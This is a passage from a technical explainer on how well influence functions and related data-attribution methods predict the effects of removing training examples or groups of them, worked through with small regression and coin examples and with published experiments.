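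The reason is that the distant point has pulled the line almost all the way to itself. Its residual is only −0.6 in the full fit, but −6 from the line through the other four points. As the point's weight falls, the line moves away from it, so its residual grows, and the remaining data constrain the line less. Halving the weight therefore moves $\theta$ by only 0.08, and removing the other half moves it by 0.82. The curve is 100 times as steep at weight 0 as at weight 1, and the weight derivative, taken at weight 1, does not measure that later steepness.

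If the measurement is a loss, its own curvature adds a further error. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) works this out for an example's own squared error, a quantity of interest to anyone trying to tell from a model whether it trained on a particular record. Linear extrapolation predicts that removing the example will raise its squared error by $2e_i^2h_i$, whereas the true increase is

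$$\frac{2e_i^2h_i}{1-h_i} + \frac{e_i^2h_i^2}{(1-h_i)^2}.$$

For the point at (6, 0), the squared error rises from 0.36 to 36, an increase of 35.64. Extrapolation predicts an increase of 0.65. Correcting for leverage raises the prediction to 6.48, and the remaining 29.16 comes from the curvature of the squared error. This second error is easy to avoid by estimating the new parameters and calculating the loss there, instead of multiplying the change in parameters by the loss's gradient at the old parameters.

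### Koh and Liang's leave-one-out test

Logistic regression has no exact formula for the effect of removing an example, so checking a prediction requires retraining. Koh and Liang did this in 2017 with a ten-class model trained on 55,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits. The model had 7,840 parameters and a modest regularisation penalty. They picked a test image that the model misclassified and selected the 500 training images with the largest predicted effects on its loss. For each of the 500, they retrained the model without that image. The predicted and actual changes in loss "matched closely", and they report the same for other test images.

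They also estimated the product of the inverse Hessian and the test gradient from random samples of the training data. The results were still accurate with 50,000 draws, fewer than the number of training images. With 5,000 draws, they were noisier but still identified the most influential images.

Leverage helps to explain this success. Logistic regression has a similar quantity, whose sum over the training examples also cannot exceed the number of parameters. With 7,840 parameters and 55,000 images, its average was at most 0.14, and probably well below that because of the penalty. Extrapolation should therefore recover most of the effect of removing a typical image.

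The result is less general than it looks because the 500 images were chosen for their large predicted effects. An example with very high leverage, like the point at (6, 0), can have a small predicted effect and a large actual one. Ranking by predicted effect is therefore liable to leave out the examples that the formula gets most wrong. A random sample of images would have avoided this bias, but most of the effects would have been tiny.

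### Taking a Newton step instead

The error in linear regression arises because the influence function uses the Hessian of all the data, including the example that is about to go. Newton's method offers a natural correction. It minimises a function by fitting a quadratic bowl to it at the current point and jumping to the bottom of the bowl. At $\hat\theta$ all the gradients sum to zero, so without example $i$ the remaining gradient is $-g_i$. If $H_i$ is the example's own contribution to the Hessian, one Newton step on the remaining loss gives

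$$\hat\theta_{-i}-\hat\theta \;\approx\; (H-H_i)^{-1} g_i.$$

Linear extrapolation is the same expression with $H$ in place of $H-H_i$.

A matrix of this kind appears briefly in Koh and Liang's derivation. They expand the gradient of the re-weighted loss around $\hat\theta$ and obtain the inverse of a sum, the Hessian plus $\epsilon$ times the example's own curvature. They drop the second term because it does not affect the derivative at $\epsilon = 0$. Removal sets $\epsilon$ to $-1/n$, where that term can matter a great deal.

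*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang et al., 2019) uses the Newton step to split the error of linear extrapolation into two parts. The first is the gap between extrapolation and the Newton step, which arises because extrapolation ignores the change in the Hessian when the example is removed, and also ignores any curvature in the measurement. The second is the gap between the Newton step and retraining, which arises because the Hessian changes again as the parameters move. For a quadratic loss, the Hessian is the same everywhere, so the Newton step gives the new parameters exactly. In the five-point regression, it moves $\theta$ by the full 0.9.

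Logistic regression is different. In its simplest case, the model has one parameter, such as the log-odds that a coin comes up heads. If the coin comes up heads 8 times in 10 tosses, the fitted value is the logarithm of 8/2, or 1.39. Removing one of the tails increases it by 0.69, to the logarithm of 8/1, or 2.08. Each toss contributes $0.8\times0.2=0.16$ to the Hessian, for a total of 1.6, and the gradient for a tail is 0.8. Linear extrapolation predicts a change of 0.8/1.6, or 0.50, and the Newton step predicts 0.8/1.44, or 0.56.

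Here most of the error remains after the Newton step. The leverage is only 0.1, so dropping one toss removes a tenth of the curvature. But the predicted probability of heads also rises from 0.80 to 0.89, so each remaining toss contributes about 0.10 to the Hessian instead of 0.16. The loss becomes flatter as the parameter moves, and neither estimate includes this flattening. With 800 heads in 1,000 tosses, removing one tail hardly changes the probability, so even linear extrapolation recovers 99.7% of the effect.

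A more extreme case is a coin with 9 heads and a single tail. Removing the tail leaves only heads, and the loss no longer has a minimum because the best-fitting log-odds are infinite. Linear extrapolation predicts that the log-odds change by 1, and the Newton step predicts 1.11. Every assumption in the derivation holds, since the loss on the full dataset has a unique minimum with an invertible Hessian. But those assumptions guarantee only that the derivative exists at weight 1, not that the loss has a minimum at weight 0.

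### Rescaled influence functions

The practical objection to the Newton step is its cost. The influence function inverts one matrix for all the examples, while the Newton step appears to need a different inverse for each. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, avoid most of this work in models such as logistic regression, where each example contributes curvature in only one direction. The Sherman–Morrison formula then reduces the Newton step to the influence function's estimate of the change in parameters, divided by $1-h_i$. For two-class logistic regression the leverage is

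$$h_i = \hat y_i(1-\hat y_i)\,x_i^\top H^{-1}x_i,$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the predicted probability of one of the classes. Computing it takes one multiplication by the inverse Hessian for each example. Rubinstein and Hopkins call the result a rescaled influence function. For a single example it is the Newton step under another name. They add up the rescaled estimates to predict the effect of removing several examples at once.

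Using a Newton step for removal is a much older idea. According to Rubinstein and Hopkins, Daryl Pregibon found in 1981 that it gave remarkably accurate leave-one-out estimates in logistic regression. *Newfluence* (2025) also applies the step to single removals in models with many parameters, and uses the Woodbury formula, a more general version of the Sherman–Morrison formula, to reduce computation.

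The correction should matter most for models with many parameters relative to their data, because their average leverage is high. Rubinstein and Hopkins tested it on logistic regressions that classify images, sounds and emails. The image and sound inputs were features extracted by a pretrained neural network. The number of parameters per training example was 0.21 for photographs of cats and dogs, 0.80 for spam emails and 1.14 for photographs of dogs and fish, with other models in between. The dogs-and-fish model has more parameters than examples, so its Hessian is invertible only because of the regularisation penalty.

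They removed groups of between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, retrained, and compared the results with the predictions. The rescaled estimates were mostly close to the true values, while estimates from ordinary influence functions were typically too small. They show this in scatter plots without summary figures, so the average improvement is hard to judge. Some rescaled estimates were visibly inaccurate, including some for the sound recordings.

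Another experiment varied the amount of data and kept the model the same. The full dataset had 40,000 film reviews, each represented by 512 numbers, which gives 0.013 parameters per example. With plenty of reviews, the ordinary and rescaled influence estimates were similar. As Rubinstein and Hopkins cut the number of reviews, the ordinary estimates became steadily less accurate, while the rescaled estimates stayed accurate until the smallest samples.

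Their test on single examples is the most direct evidence about leave-one-out. They took a test image, gave it the wrong label and added it to the training data of a model that distinguishes cars from trucks. They then predicted how removing the image would change the model's output on that same image. The ordinary influence function tended to underestimate the change, while the rescaled version was much closer. A mislabelled example with high leverage can pull the model towards itself until its residual is small, as the point at (6, 0) does, so anyone who uses influence functions to look for tampered data may miss it. Rubinstein and Hopkins do not claim that rescaling is a secure defence against deliberate attacks.

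Rescaling also helps explain why influence functions often rank examples well even when they underestimate the effects. If every example has about the same leverage, dividing by $1-h_i$ multiplies all the estimates by about the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. This tends to happen with randomly generated data. For example, in linear regression with normally distributed inputs and twice as many examples as parameters, the factor is close to 2 for every example. Real datasets contain unusual examples with much larger factors, which influence functions can rank too low.

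### How the errors scale

For a fixed number of parameters, the error in linear extrapolation vanishes as the amount of data grows, as it did for the mean. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026) studies the case where the numbers of parameters and examples grow in proportion, and derives the exact limiting distribution of leave-one-out influences for convex models with normally distributed inputs. In that case, the average leverage in linear regression, $d/n$, does not shrink as data is added. With half as many parameters as examples, linear extrapolation misses about half of a typical removal effect at any sample size.

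Until recently, the proven error bounds for logistic regression were too weak to show why the Newton step does better. Koh and colleagues' 2019 bound divides by the cube of the loss's smallest curvature, including the curvature that the penalty adds. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, point out that this makes such bounds very loose. At the penalty size that usually gives the best test performance, the bound grows with the number of examples, even though the actual error shrinks.

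Earlier proofs also required the loss to have at least some fixed amount of curvature, either everywhere or along a path whose end one can find only by retraining. Logistic regression without a penalty fails this condition because, as in the coin example, its curvature shrinks toward zero as the parameters grow. Rubinstein and Hopkins require enough curvature only near the point where the Newton step lands, and a Hessian that changes slowly along the step. Under those conditions, they prove that the loss on the remaining examples has a minimum close to the Newton estimate. One can check both conditions without retraining. They cannot both hold for the coin with a single tail, because the loss has no minimum once the tail is removed.

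To get concrete rates, they analysed logistic regression with random bell-curve inputs, $d$ parameters and $n$ examples, where $d$ is much smaller than $\sqrt n$. For the removal of one randomly chosen example, their results give these typical errors in the parameters, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors:

$$\text{Newton step: } \frac{d}{n^2}, \qquad \text{linear extrapolation: } \frac{d^{3/2}}{n^2}.$$

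In this setting, removing one example moves the parameters by about $\sqrt d/n$. Dividing each method's error by this distance gives a relative error of about $\sqrt d/n$ for the Newton step and $d/n$ for extrapolation. Since $d/n$ is again the average leverage, the rule from linear regression carries over to a model with no exact formula. With 100 parameters and a million examples, the relative errors are roughly 0.001% and 0.01%, so the choice of method hardly matters.

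The choice matters when $d$ is a sizeable fraction of $n$, a case the theorem does not cover. Rubinstein and Hopkins expect much the same scaling to continue there for randomly chosen removals. If so, extrapolation would miss a fixed fraction of the effect at any sample size, while the relative error of the Newton step would keep shrinking. Their result concerns typical examples in logistic regression with random inputs, which they describe as a deliberately simple model, so it does not rule out large errors for an unusual example in a real dataset.

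### Conditions for close agreement

The most useful condition is small leverage, because one can check it from the full fit alone. In linear regression, extrapolation recovers a fraction $1-h_i$ of the change in parameters for an example with leverage $h_i$, so it misses 1% of the change when the leverage is 0.01 and half when it is 0.5. In logistic regression, the removal must also leave the predicted probabilities nearly unchanged, as the ten coin tosses show. A low average leverage is not enough, because a dataset of 20,000 patients can have a low average and still contain four children with high leverage.

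Strong regularisation lowers every leverage. The five-point regression shows what happens with a penalty of $\lambda\theta^2$ that stays the same after the distant point goes:

| Penalty $\lambda$ | $\theta$ with all five points | Leverage of (6, 0) | Actual change on removal | Linear extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.90 | +0.9 | +0.09 |
| 40 | 0.05 | 0.45 | +0.041 | +0.0225 |
| 360 | 0.01 | 0.09 | +0.00099 | +0.00090 |

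With the largest penalty, extrapolation recovers 91% of the effect, but the effect is about a thousandth of its original size. The penalty improves the agreement mainly by making the model almost unresponsive to its data. Koh and colleagues prove a general bound for single examples in two-class linear classifiers. The Newton step's estimated effect on a linear prediction is at most $1+\sigma_{\max}/\lambda$ times the extrapolated one, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of the unpenalised loss and $\lambda$ here is the curvature that the penalty adds. The bound is useful only when the penalty is comparable to that largest curvature. The penalty was far smaller in their experiments, where they chose it by performance on held-out data. On the photographs of dogs and fish, Rubinstein and Hopkins found the ordinary influence function accurate only under strong regularisation.

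The loss must also be smooth. Koh and Liang trained a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose loss is zero for examples it classifies correctly by a wide enough margin and rises linearly for the rest. The loss has a kink where the two parts meet and no curvature elsewhere, so its second derivative doesn't reflect how close an example is to the kink. As a result, the influence function greatly overestimated the effects of removal. Koh and Liang then kept the trained model but replaced the kink with a tight curve when calculating influence. For the 100 most influential examples, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.95, and it was still 0.91 with a curve 100 times as wide.

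Finally, training must reach the minimum. Suppose training on the five points stops early, with $\theta$ at 0.15 instead of 0.1. Removing one of the points at (1, 1) and training to completion gives 0.077, an apparent removal effect of −0.073. Only −0.023 of this comes from removing the point, and the other −0.05 from finishing the training. Koh and Liang show that, close to a minimum, unfinished training adds roughly the same offset to the parameter change for every example. This offset distorts the apparent sizes of the effects more than their ranking. Rubinstein and Hopkins used a very strict stopping rule in their retraining experiments so that the comparison would not depend on where training started.

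## What changes when groups of examples are removed?

Low leverage makes linear extrapolation reliable for one example at a time. But people often ask about many examples at once, such as everything from one website, hospital or annotator. Each example may have low leverage even though the group supplies nearly all the evidence on some question.

### Predictions that add up

To predict the effect of removing a group $S$, linear extrapolation takes all of its weights from 1 to 0 at once. The predicted change is

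$$\nabla m(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\sum_{i\in S} g_i,$$

which is the sum of the predictions for the individual members. Once every example has a score, predicting the effect of removing any group takes only addition.

The predictions add up only if the measurement stays the same from group to group. Koh and colleagues also studied the self-loss, the total loss on the removed examples themselves. This measurement changes with the group, so the predictions don't add up and each group needs its own calculation.

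Even for a fixed measurement, the actual effect of removing a group of examples need not equal the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. For example, if the regression through the origin has four points at $x=1$, $y=1$ and two copies of the distant point (6, 0) instead of one, the fitted $\theta$ is 4/76, or about 0.053.

| Points removed | Actual change in $\theta$ | Linear extrapolation |
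|---|---|---|
| One copy of (6, 0) | +0.047 | +0.025 |
| Both copies of (6, 0) | +0.947 | +0.050 |
| One point (1, 1) | −0.0126 | −0.0125 |
| All four points (1, 1) | −0.053 | −0.050 |

One copy pulls the line down almost as far as two do, so removing only one has little effect. When both are removed, the line passes through the remaining four points. The effects of the two single removals sum to 0.095, a tenth of the effect of removing both, and the two extrapolations sum to 0.050, about a nineteenth of it.

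Exact leave-one-out retraining therefore doesn't solve the problem. When the dataset has only one copy of the distant point, removing it moves $\theta$ by 0.9. When there are two copies, removing one moves $\theta$ by 0.047, and the extrapolated effect falls from 0.09 to 0.025. An example can be unimportant under both definitions simply because the dataset contains another one like it.

The extrapolations for the two distant copies and for the four ordinary points are the same size, but the actual effects of removing these groups differ by a factor of 18. Without a penalty, the gradients sum to zero at the minimum, so the extrapolations for any group and for the rest of the dataset are always the same size.

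Duplicates cause opposite errors when adding and removing data. Adding the first copy of (6, 0) has nearly all of the effect, so someone choosing data would overvalue the second copy by counting it equally. Removing one copy has little effect while the other remains, so someone deleting data would leave most of the effect in place by stopping there.

### Amplification and cancellation

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, studied how to find the group of a given size whose removal changes a measurement the most. For linear regression they start from an exact formula for removing any group:

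$$\hat\theta_{-S}-\hat\theta = -A^{-1}X_S^\top\,(I-M_S)^{-1}e_S, \qquad M_S = X_S A^{-1}X_S^\top.$$

Here $A$ is again the sum of $x_jx_j^\top$ over the full dataset, the rows of $X_S$ are the inputs of the removed examples, and $e_S$ contains their residuals. The diagonal entries of $M_S$ are the leverages, and the other entries are cross-leverages, $x_i^\top A^{-1}x_j$, which measure how much the prediction for one example changes when the true value of another rises by 1.

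The inverse expands into a series, $I + M_S + M_S^2 + \dots$, whose first term gives linear extrapolation. For the two copies of (6, 0), each term contributes 0.947 times as much as the one before. The first two terms add up to a predicted change of 0.097, and it takes 43 terms to reach 90% of the true effect. A second-order correction therefore helps little when a group supplies most of the curvature.

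Hu and colleagues use the term amplification for a joint effect that is much larger than the sum of the single effects. If a dataset contains $c$ identical copies of an example, each with leverage $h$, then removing them all has

$$\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times the effect of removing one. For the two distant copies, $h$ is 0.474 and the ratio is 20. There is no upper limit as $h$ approaches $1/c$. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe total effects much larger than the sum as the usual pattern for groups of related examples.

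The opposite can also happen. Fit a line with an intercept to the points (0, 0), (1, 3), (2, 0) and (3, 30), and let the measurement be the intercept, which is −4.8. Removing (3, 30) raises it by 5.8, and removing (2, 0) raises it by 1.8. Removing both raises it by only 4.8, less than removing (3, 30) alone. Hu and colleagues call this cancellation. The outlier at (3, 30) tilts the line so steeply that (2, 0) helps lower the intercept, but without the outlier, (2, 0) no longer does.

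Hu and colleagues prove that in linear regression, the two examples with the largest single effects may not be the most influential pair, even when those effects are exact. Here those examples are (3, 30) and (2, 0). A method they call adaptive removes the top example, refits the model and recalculates every effect before choosing the next. After (3, 30) is removed, the best choice is (0, 0), whose removal raises the intercept by another 5, for a total of 10.8. On the full data, removing (0, 0) lowers the intercept by 11.2, so it ranks last by single effect.

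In the experiments, the adaptive method found groups with more influence than the one-pass method did at every group size tested. The models were a linear regression for concrete strength, a logistic regression, and a small neural network for handwritten digits. The adaptive method requires refitting the model after every removal. For the neural network, the experiments averaged over five models at each step and used approximations to reduce computation. The method can still fail when the most influential group does not contain the most influential single example, because it never reverses its first choice. Clusters of near-duplicates are a likely cause, since no member has a large effect by itself.

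### Why rankings can survive

Group predictions worked better on real data than in these small examples when Koh and colleagues tested them in 2019. They trained logistic regressions on five datasets and built 1,700 groups for each, or slightly fewer for the handwritten digits. Each group contained between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. Most groups were deliberately made up of related examples, which shared a feature value, had similar gradients, or strongly influenced the same test input. They then retrained the models without each group in turn.

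Predicted and actual effects had similar rankings, with Spearman correlations between 0.89 and 0.99 for test predictions, test losses and self-losses. The predicted sizes could be far off, and were usually too small except for groups whose removal lowers the test loss. A convex loss flattens as it falls, so a straight-line estimate overstates the drop, which works against the usual underestimate.

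The predicted ranking of groups is still right if the predictions are all too small by about the same factor, as with single examples of similar leverage. If a group is a fair cross-section of the data, removing it as a fraction $\alpha$ of the examples also removes about a fraction $\alpha$ of the curvature in every direction. In linear regression, the true effect is then about $1/(1-\alpha)$ times the prediction, or 1.33 times for a group containing a quarter of the data. This factor is nearly the same for all such groups of the same size.

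Coherent groups remove more than their share of the curvature in some directions, so their factors vary more. The experiment's design probably helped to limit how much this changed the ranking. The group sizes varied a hundredfold, and 1,200 of the 1,700 groups were chosen for their strongly positive or negative influence on a test loss. The predicted effects were therefore spread so widely that two groups can have quite different factors and still keep their order. Koh and colleagues could not fully explain the result, because their theory allows much more scatter than they observed.

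Their results for naturally occurring groups don't depend on this design. In a dataset of sentence pairs written by 380 crowdworkers, they predicted the effect of removing each worker's examples from a simple classifier's training data. The rank correlation between the predicted effects and those measured by retraining was 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genre of the test sentences. The number of examples a worker had written predicted that worker's influence poorly.

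Koh and colleagues also built two artificial datasets on which the ranking fails. On both, they compared linear extrapolation with the Newton step, which had closely matched retraining on most of their real datasets.

In one dataset, repeated points lie along two perpendicular axes, so the points on one axis add no curvature along the other. Removing copies of a point leaves plenty of curvature along one axis and very little along the other. As a result, groups with the same predicted effect can have very different estimated effects, as the distant and ordinary points did in the table above.

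For the other dataset, Koh and colleagues generated 120 random points with 60 inputs each. They picked the pairs of points for which the two methods disagreed most about the direction in which removal would move the parameters. They then solved for a test input on which the two sets of estimates were almost uncorrelated, and for some pairs even the signs disagreed. Because they searched for this failure, the result proves that the ranking can fail but doesn't show how often.

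### Averaging over many training sets

Leave-one-out and the weight derivative both measure an example's effect with the rest of the full dataset present. Redundant examples can get some credit if their effects are also measured on smaller datasets, some of which will lack their duplicates.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, define subsampled influence in this way. Write $f(S)$ for the measurement after training on a subset $S$. The subsampled influence of example $i$ is

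$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big],$$

where $S$ is a random set of $m-1$ other examples. They subtract in the opposite order from the removal effect, and their measurement is the probability of classifying a test image correctly.

Estimating this average takes far fewer trainings than leave-one-out because every model provides evidence about every example. Feldman and Zhang train many models on random subsets. For each example, they subtract the average result of the models trained without it from the average of those trained with it. Reaching a standard error of $\sigma$ takes on the order of $1/\sigma^2$ trainings in total, compared with $n/\sigma^2$ for direct leave-one-out. With 50,000 examples and a standard error of 0.1, that means hundreds of trainings instead of millions.

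They trained 4,000 models for each of two smaller image collections and 2,000 for the much larger ImageNet, each on a subset containing 70% of the data. They bounded the typical error of their estimates at 0.035 for the smaller collections and 0.049 for ImageNet, so they looked only for effects of at least 0.15. On ImageNet, they found 1,641 pairs in which a training image that the model had memorised changed the accuracy on a test image by at least that much. These pairs included 1,462 different test images, and 1,298 of them depended this strongly on only one training image.

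For the duplicated regression point, suppose that the four ordinary points are always present and each copy of (6, 0) is present half of the time. Removing one copy changes $\theta$ by 0.047 if the other is present and by 0.9 if it isn't, for an average of 0.474, ten times the leave-one-out effect. If each copy is present 70% of the time, the average drops to 0.30, so the definition has to specify the size of the subsets.

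*Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) uses random subsets to fit a second model, called a datamodel. A datamodel takes a list of which examples are in the training set and predicts the trained network's output on one test input. A linear datamodel gives each training example a coefficient and adds up the coefficients of the examples present. If the examples enter the subsets almost independently, each example's ideal coefficient is close to its subsampled influence. Ilyas and colleagues also add a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero.

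"Datamodels: Predicting Predictions from Training Data" reports results from 300,000 networks trained on random halves of CIFAR-10. Each network took 17 seconds to train, or about a week in total on a machine with eight fast processors. Outputs on new random halves were predicted by adding up one coefficient for each training image included. The correlation between predicted and actual outputs was above 0.99, so additivity can be an excellent approximation for random subsets even in neural networks. For half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 training images (0.4% of the data), chosen using the coefficients, was enough to make the model's answer wrong.

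Ghorbani and Zou, in *Data Shapley* (2019), were interested in how to value data fairly. They reject leave-one-out as inequitable and use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the gains from cooperation. It averages an example's contribution over subsets of every size, giving each size equal weight:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{|S|=k,\ i\notin S}\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big].$$

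*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) notes that the Shapley value is the only valuation that satisfies a particular set of axioms. One of the standard axioms is that the shares add up to the total effect of having the data. If we treat the two copies of (6, 0) as the only contributors and keep the ordinary points fixed, each copy gets 0.474, and the shares sum to the joint effect of 0.947, up to rounding.

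Feldman and Zhang describe their measure as closely related to the Shapley value when the subsets contain half of the data. The two measures agree for two copies of an example but not for ten. With ten copies, a random half has a 1 in 512 chance of leaving out the other nine. Each copy's average effect drops to 0.008, whereas the Shapley value gives each copy 0.099, a tenth of the total. Averaging over random halves therefore gives a sizable value to an example with one or two duplicates but not to one with many.

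The Shapley value handles large clusters by giving tiny training sets as much weight as nearly complete ones, but a model trained on a handful of examples may be nothing like the one in use. Computing it exactly also requires a model for every subset, which is more than a million models for 20 examples, so researchers estimate it from random samples. An example's value also depends on the dataset it belongs to. The distant point, for instance, is worth 0.9 without a duplicate and 0.474 with one. *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (2020) points out this drawback and proposes averaging an example's value over datasets drawn from the same source.

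None of these averages can predict the effect of every removal, because each gives an example a single number. A score of 0.474 for each copy gives the right total for removing both, but it is ten times too large for removing one. The leave-one-out effect is right for removing one copy, but adding the effects of the two copies gives a total ten times too small for removing both.

### The linear datamodeling score

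Models trained on random subsets can also serve as a test of scores that come from somewhere else. The usual test is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023. One draws random subsets $S_1, S_2, \dots$ of the training data, often halves, and retrains on each. The attribution method predicts the result for a subset by adding up the scores $s_i$ of the examples in it. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predictions and the results:

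$$\mathrm{LDS} = \operatorname{Spearman}\Big(\big\{\textstyle\sum_{i\in S_j}s_i\big\}_j,\ \big\{f(S_j)\big\}_j\Big).$$

Researchers usually average this over many test inputs. The scores here must have the same sign as an example's contribution when it is in the training set, so removal effects must be negated.

A method can have a high LDS even when the sizes it predicts are wrong. In the regression with duplicates, if the ordinary points are always kept, there are four possible training sets: one with neither copy, two with one copy, and one with both. Any method that gives the two copies the same negative score ranks these sets perfectly, whether the score is −0.025, −0.474 or −1,000. Even the best-fitting linear datamodel, which also has a rank correlation of 1, is off by 0.21 for every set. With both copies present, for example, it predicts a $\theta$ of −0.16 instead of 0.05.

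A high LDS also doesn't show that a method can predict the effect of removing a coherent group. If a cluster contains 20 near-duplicates, a random half of the data leaves out all of them about once in a million draws. The test therefore almost never includes the removals for which adding up scores is least accurate.

Hu and colleagues object that the LDS assumes additive effects, and ask whether a method with a higher score is better or just fits this assumption. The objection seems too strong for random subsets. If effects on random halves were far from additive, no additive method could score highly, and Ilyas and colleagues' correlations above 0.99 suggest that the effects can be very close to additive. The objection is more convincing when researchers use a high LDS to justify claims about removing all the data from one source.

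### Going beyond addition

Predictions for groups have the same two sources of error as predictions for single examples. Linear extrapolation ignores both the curvature that the removed examples contributed to the training loss and the curvature of the measurement. Recent corrections each address one of these errors.

In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) focus on how the parameters change. A predicted group effect near zero may mean that no member matters much, or that large opposing effects cancel out. They divide the group into clusters, calculate each cluster's predicted parameter change, and then adjust how much each cluster contributes, using a formula that subtracts the removed examples' curvature. This is in effect a Newton step restricted to a few directions. For the two copies of (6, 0), a single cluster without damping gives the exact answer of 0.947.

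Choi and colleagues report more accurate predictions than the plain sum gives for a logistic regression and two neural networks. However, they compared the predictions with the proximal Bregman response function, not with retraining. This function raises or lowers the loss on chosen examples while keeping the model close to its trained parameters and predictions. They also drew the groups at random, so the results are little evidence of how accurate the predictions are for clusters of similar examples.

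Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, correct for the curvature of the measurement. If $\Delta_S$ is the extrapolated change in the parameters, their estimate is

$$\nabla m^\top\Delta_S+\tfrac12\,\Delta_S^\top\,(\nabla^2 m)\,\Delta_S.$$

The second term is a sum of contributions, one for each pair of examples. In two-class logistic regression, a pair of similar examples contributes positively if they have the same label and negatively if their labels differ, where similarity accounts for the curvature.

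The paper tests the estimate by retraining models without groups of similar examples, on six combinations of dataset and model ranging from logistic regression to a nine-layer image network. The correction raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects in all six, by as much as 0.67. The paper avoids calling this test a linear datamodeling score (LDS) because its predictions are not sums of individual scores.

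In the regression with duplicates, the correction misses part of the effect of removing both copies. If the measurement is $\theta$, it has no curvature, so the second term is zero and the predicted effect stays at 0.050. If the measurement is the squared error on a test point at (1, 1), removing both copies lowers it by 0.898. Linear extrapolation predicts a drop of 0.094, and the correction reduces that prediction to 0.092, slightly further from the actual drop.

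The choice of measurement may explain why the correction did so well in the experiments. Heo and colleagues measured the average loss on held-out data. Hu and colleagues point out that when the measurement is the training loss, influence functions give every example a score of zero, because the gradient of that loss is zero at the minimum. The average held-out loss resembles the training loss, so its gradient is probably small too, and the curvature term would then account for much of the change. The correction may help less when the measurement is the loss on a single test input.

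Heo and colleagues also used the estimate to choose training data, where redundant examples waste space in a limited set. When they chose a few hundred handwritten digits by ordinary influence scores, a few of the ten digits dominated the sets, and models trained on those sets did worse than models trained on random choices. The corrected method adds one example at a time and lowers the scores of candidates that resemble those already chosen. Its selections covered the digits about as evenly as random ones and produced better models.

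The same pattern appeared when Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, was fine-tuned on 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples. The average score over seven tasks was 57.3 when the examples were selected with ordinary influence scores, 63.0 with random selection and 66.9 with the corrected method. On school mathematics problems, accuracy was 19.4% with ordinary influence scores and 46.8% with random selection. Two methods that chose examples resembling the target problems reached about 58% on that task, higher than any of the other three.

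Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, score a group by how much more uncertain the prediction for a test input would become without it, which changes the quantity being measured instead of correcting the estimate. For the regression with duplicates and very little prior knowledge of $\theta$, removing one copy of (6, 0) loses 0.32 units of information and removing both loses 1.47, so the score reflects that the copies matter more together. However, the score does not depend on the examples' labels, so it can't show whether a group helps or harms the prediction.

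Finding the group whose removal loses the most information takes too much computation for large datasets, so Tailor and colleagues look for the group that would reduce uncertainty the most if it were the only training data. This favours varied groups, since a second copy of an example adds little to the first. They justify the substitution by proving that the two scores agree in the limit of very noisy data. But in that limit both scores become sums over individual examples, so the proof does not cover the interactions between duplicates that the original score accounts for.

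## Why do the two definitions disagree in neural networks?

In convex models, linear extrapolation is the only source of disagreement, but neural networks add others. In one of the few early tests on a deep network, Koh and Liang reported good agreement between up-weighting estimates and retraining for an image network with about 2,600 parameters. Later tests on larger networks mostly found poor agreement. Researchers still dispute whether the estimates were bad or retraining was the wrong thing to compare them with.

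### The evidence for fragility

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested networks ranging from a tiny classifier of iris flowers to a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. After removing an example, they retrained from the already trained parameters (a warm start), usually for about 6% of the original number of steps.

The iris network was small enough that its exact Hessian could be inverted, which ruled out errors from approximating the inverse. The rank correlation between estimated and retrained effects was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and making it deeper also reduced agreement. The loss curved more sharply in deeper networks, which may make a first-order estimate less accurate.

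The experiments on larger networks used the test image with the highest loss and the 40 training images with the highest influence scores. The table gives the rank correlations for handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10), with the networks ordered roughly from shallowest to deepest.

| Network | Digits, weight decay | Digits, none | Photographs, weight decay | Photographs, none |
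|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

With weight decay, agreement falls steadily with depth on both datasets. Weight decay improved agreement for every network trained on the digits, but for three of the five networks trained on photographs, agreement was better without it.

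Each number in the table comes from a single test image, but correlations for the small network ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. The correlations also dropped considerably when Basu and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring training images with ones at the 30th percentile of the scores. Those images probably have small effects, which noise in the retraining would easily hide.

On ImageNet, all the correlations were below 0.15. As a check, Basu and colleagues then continued training for two more epochs without removing any images. The loss on one of their two test images fell by 0.68, much more than removing one image out of 1.2 million would change it. The supposed ground truth was therefore largely a measurement of the effect of extra training.

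These experiments showed that agreement was often poor, but not why. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) still described the reason as unclear in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, and re-examined the metrics and procedures that researchers use to validate the estimates.

### Five differences between retraining and influence

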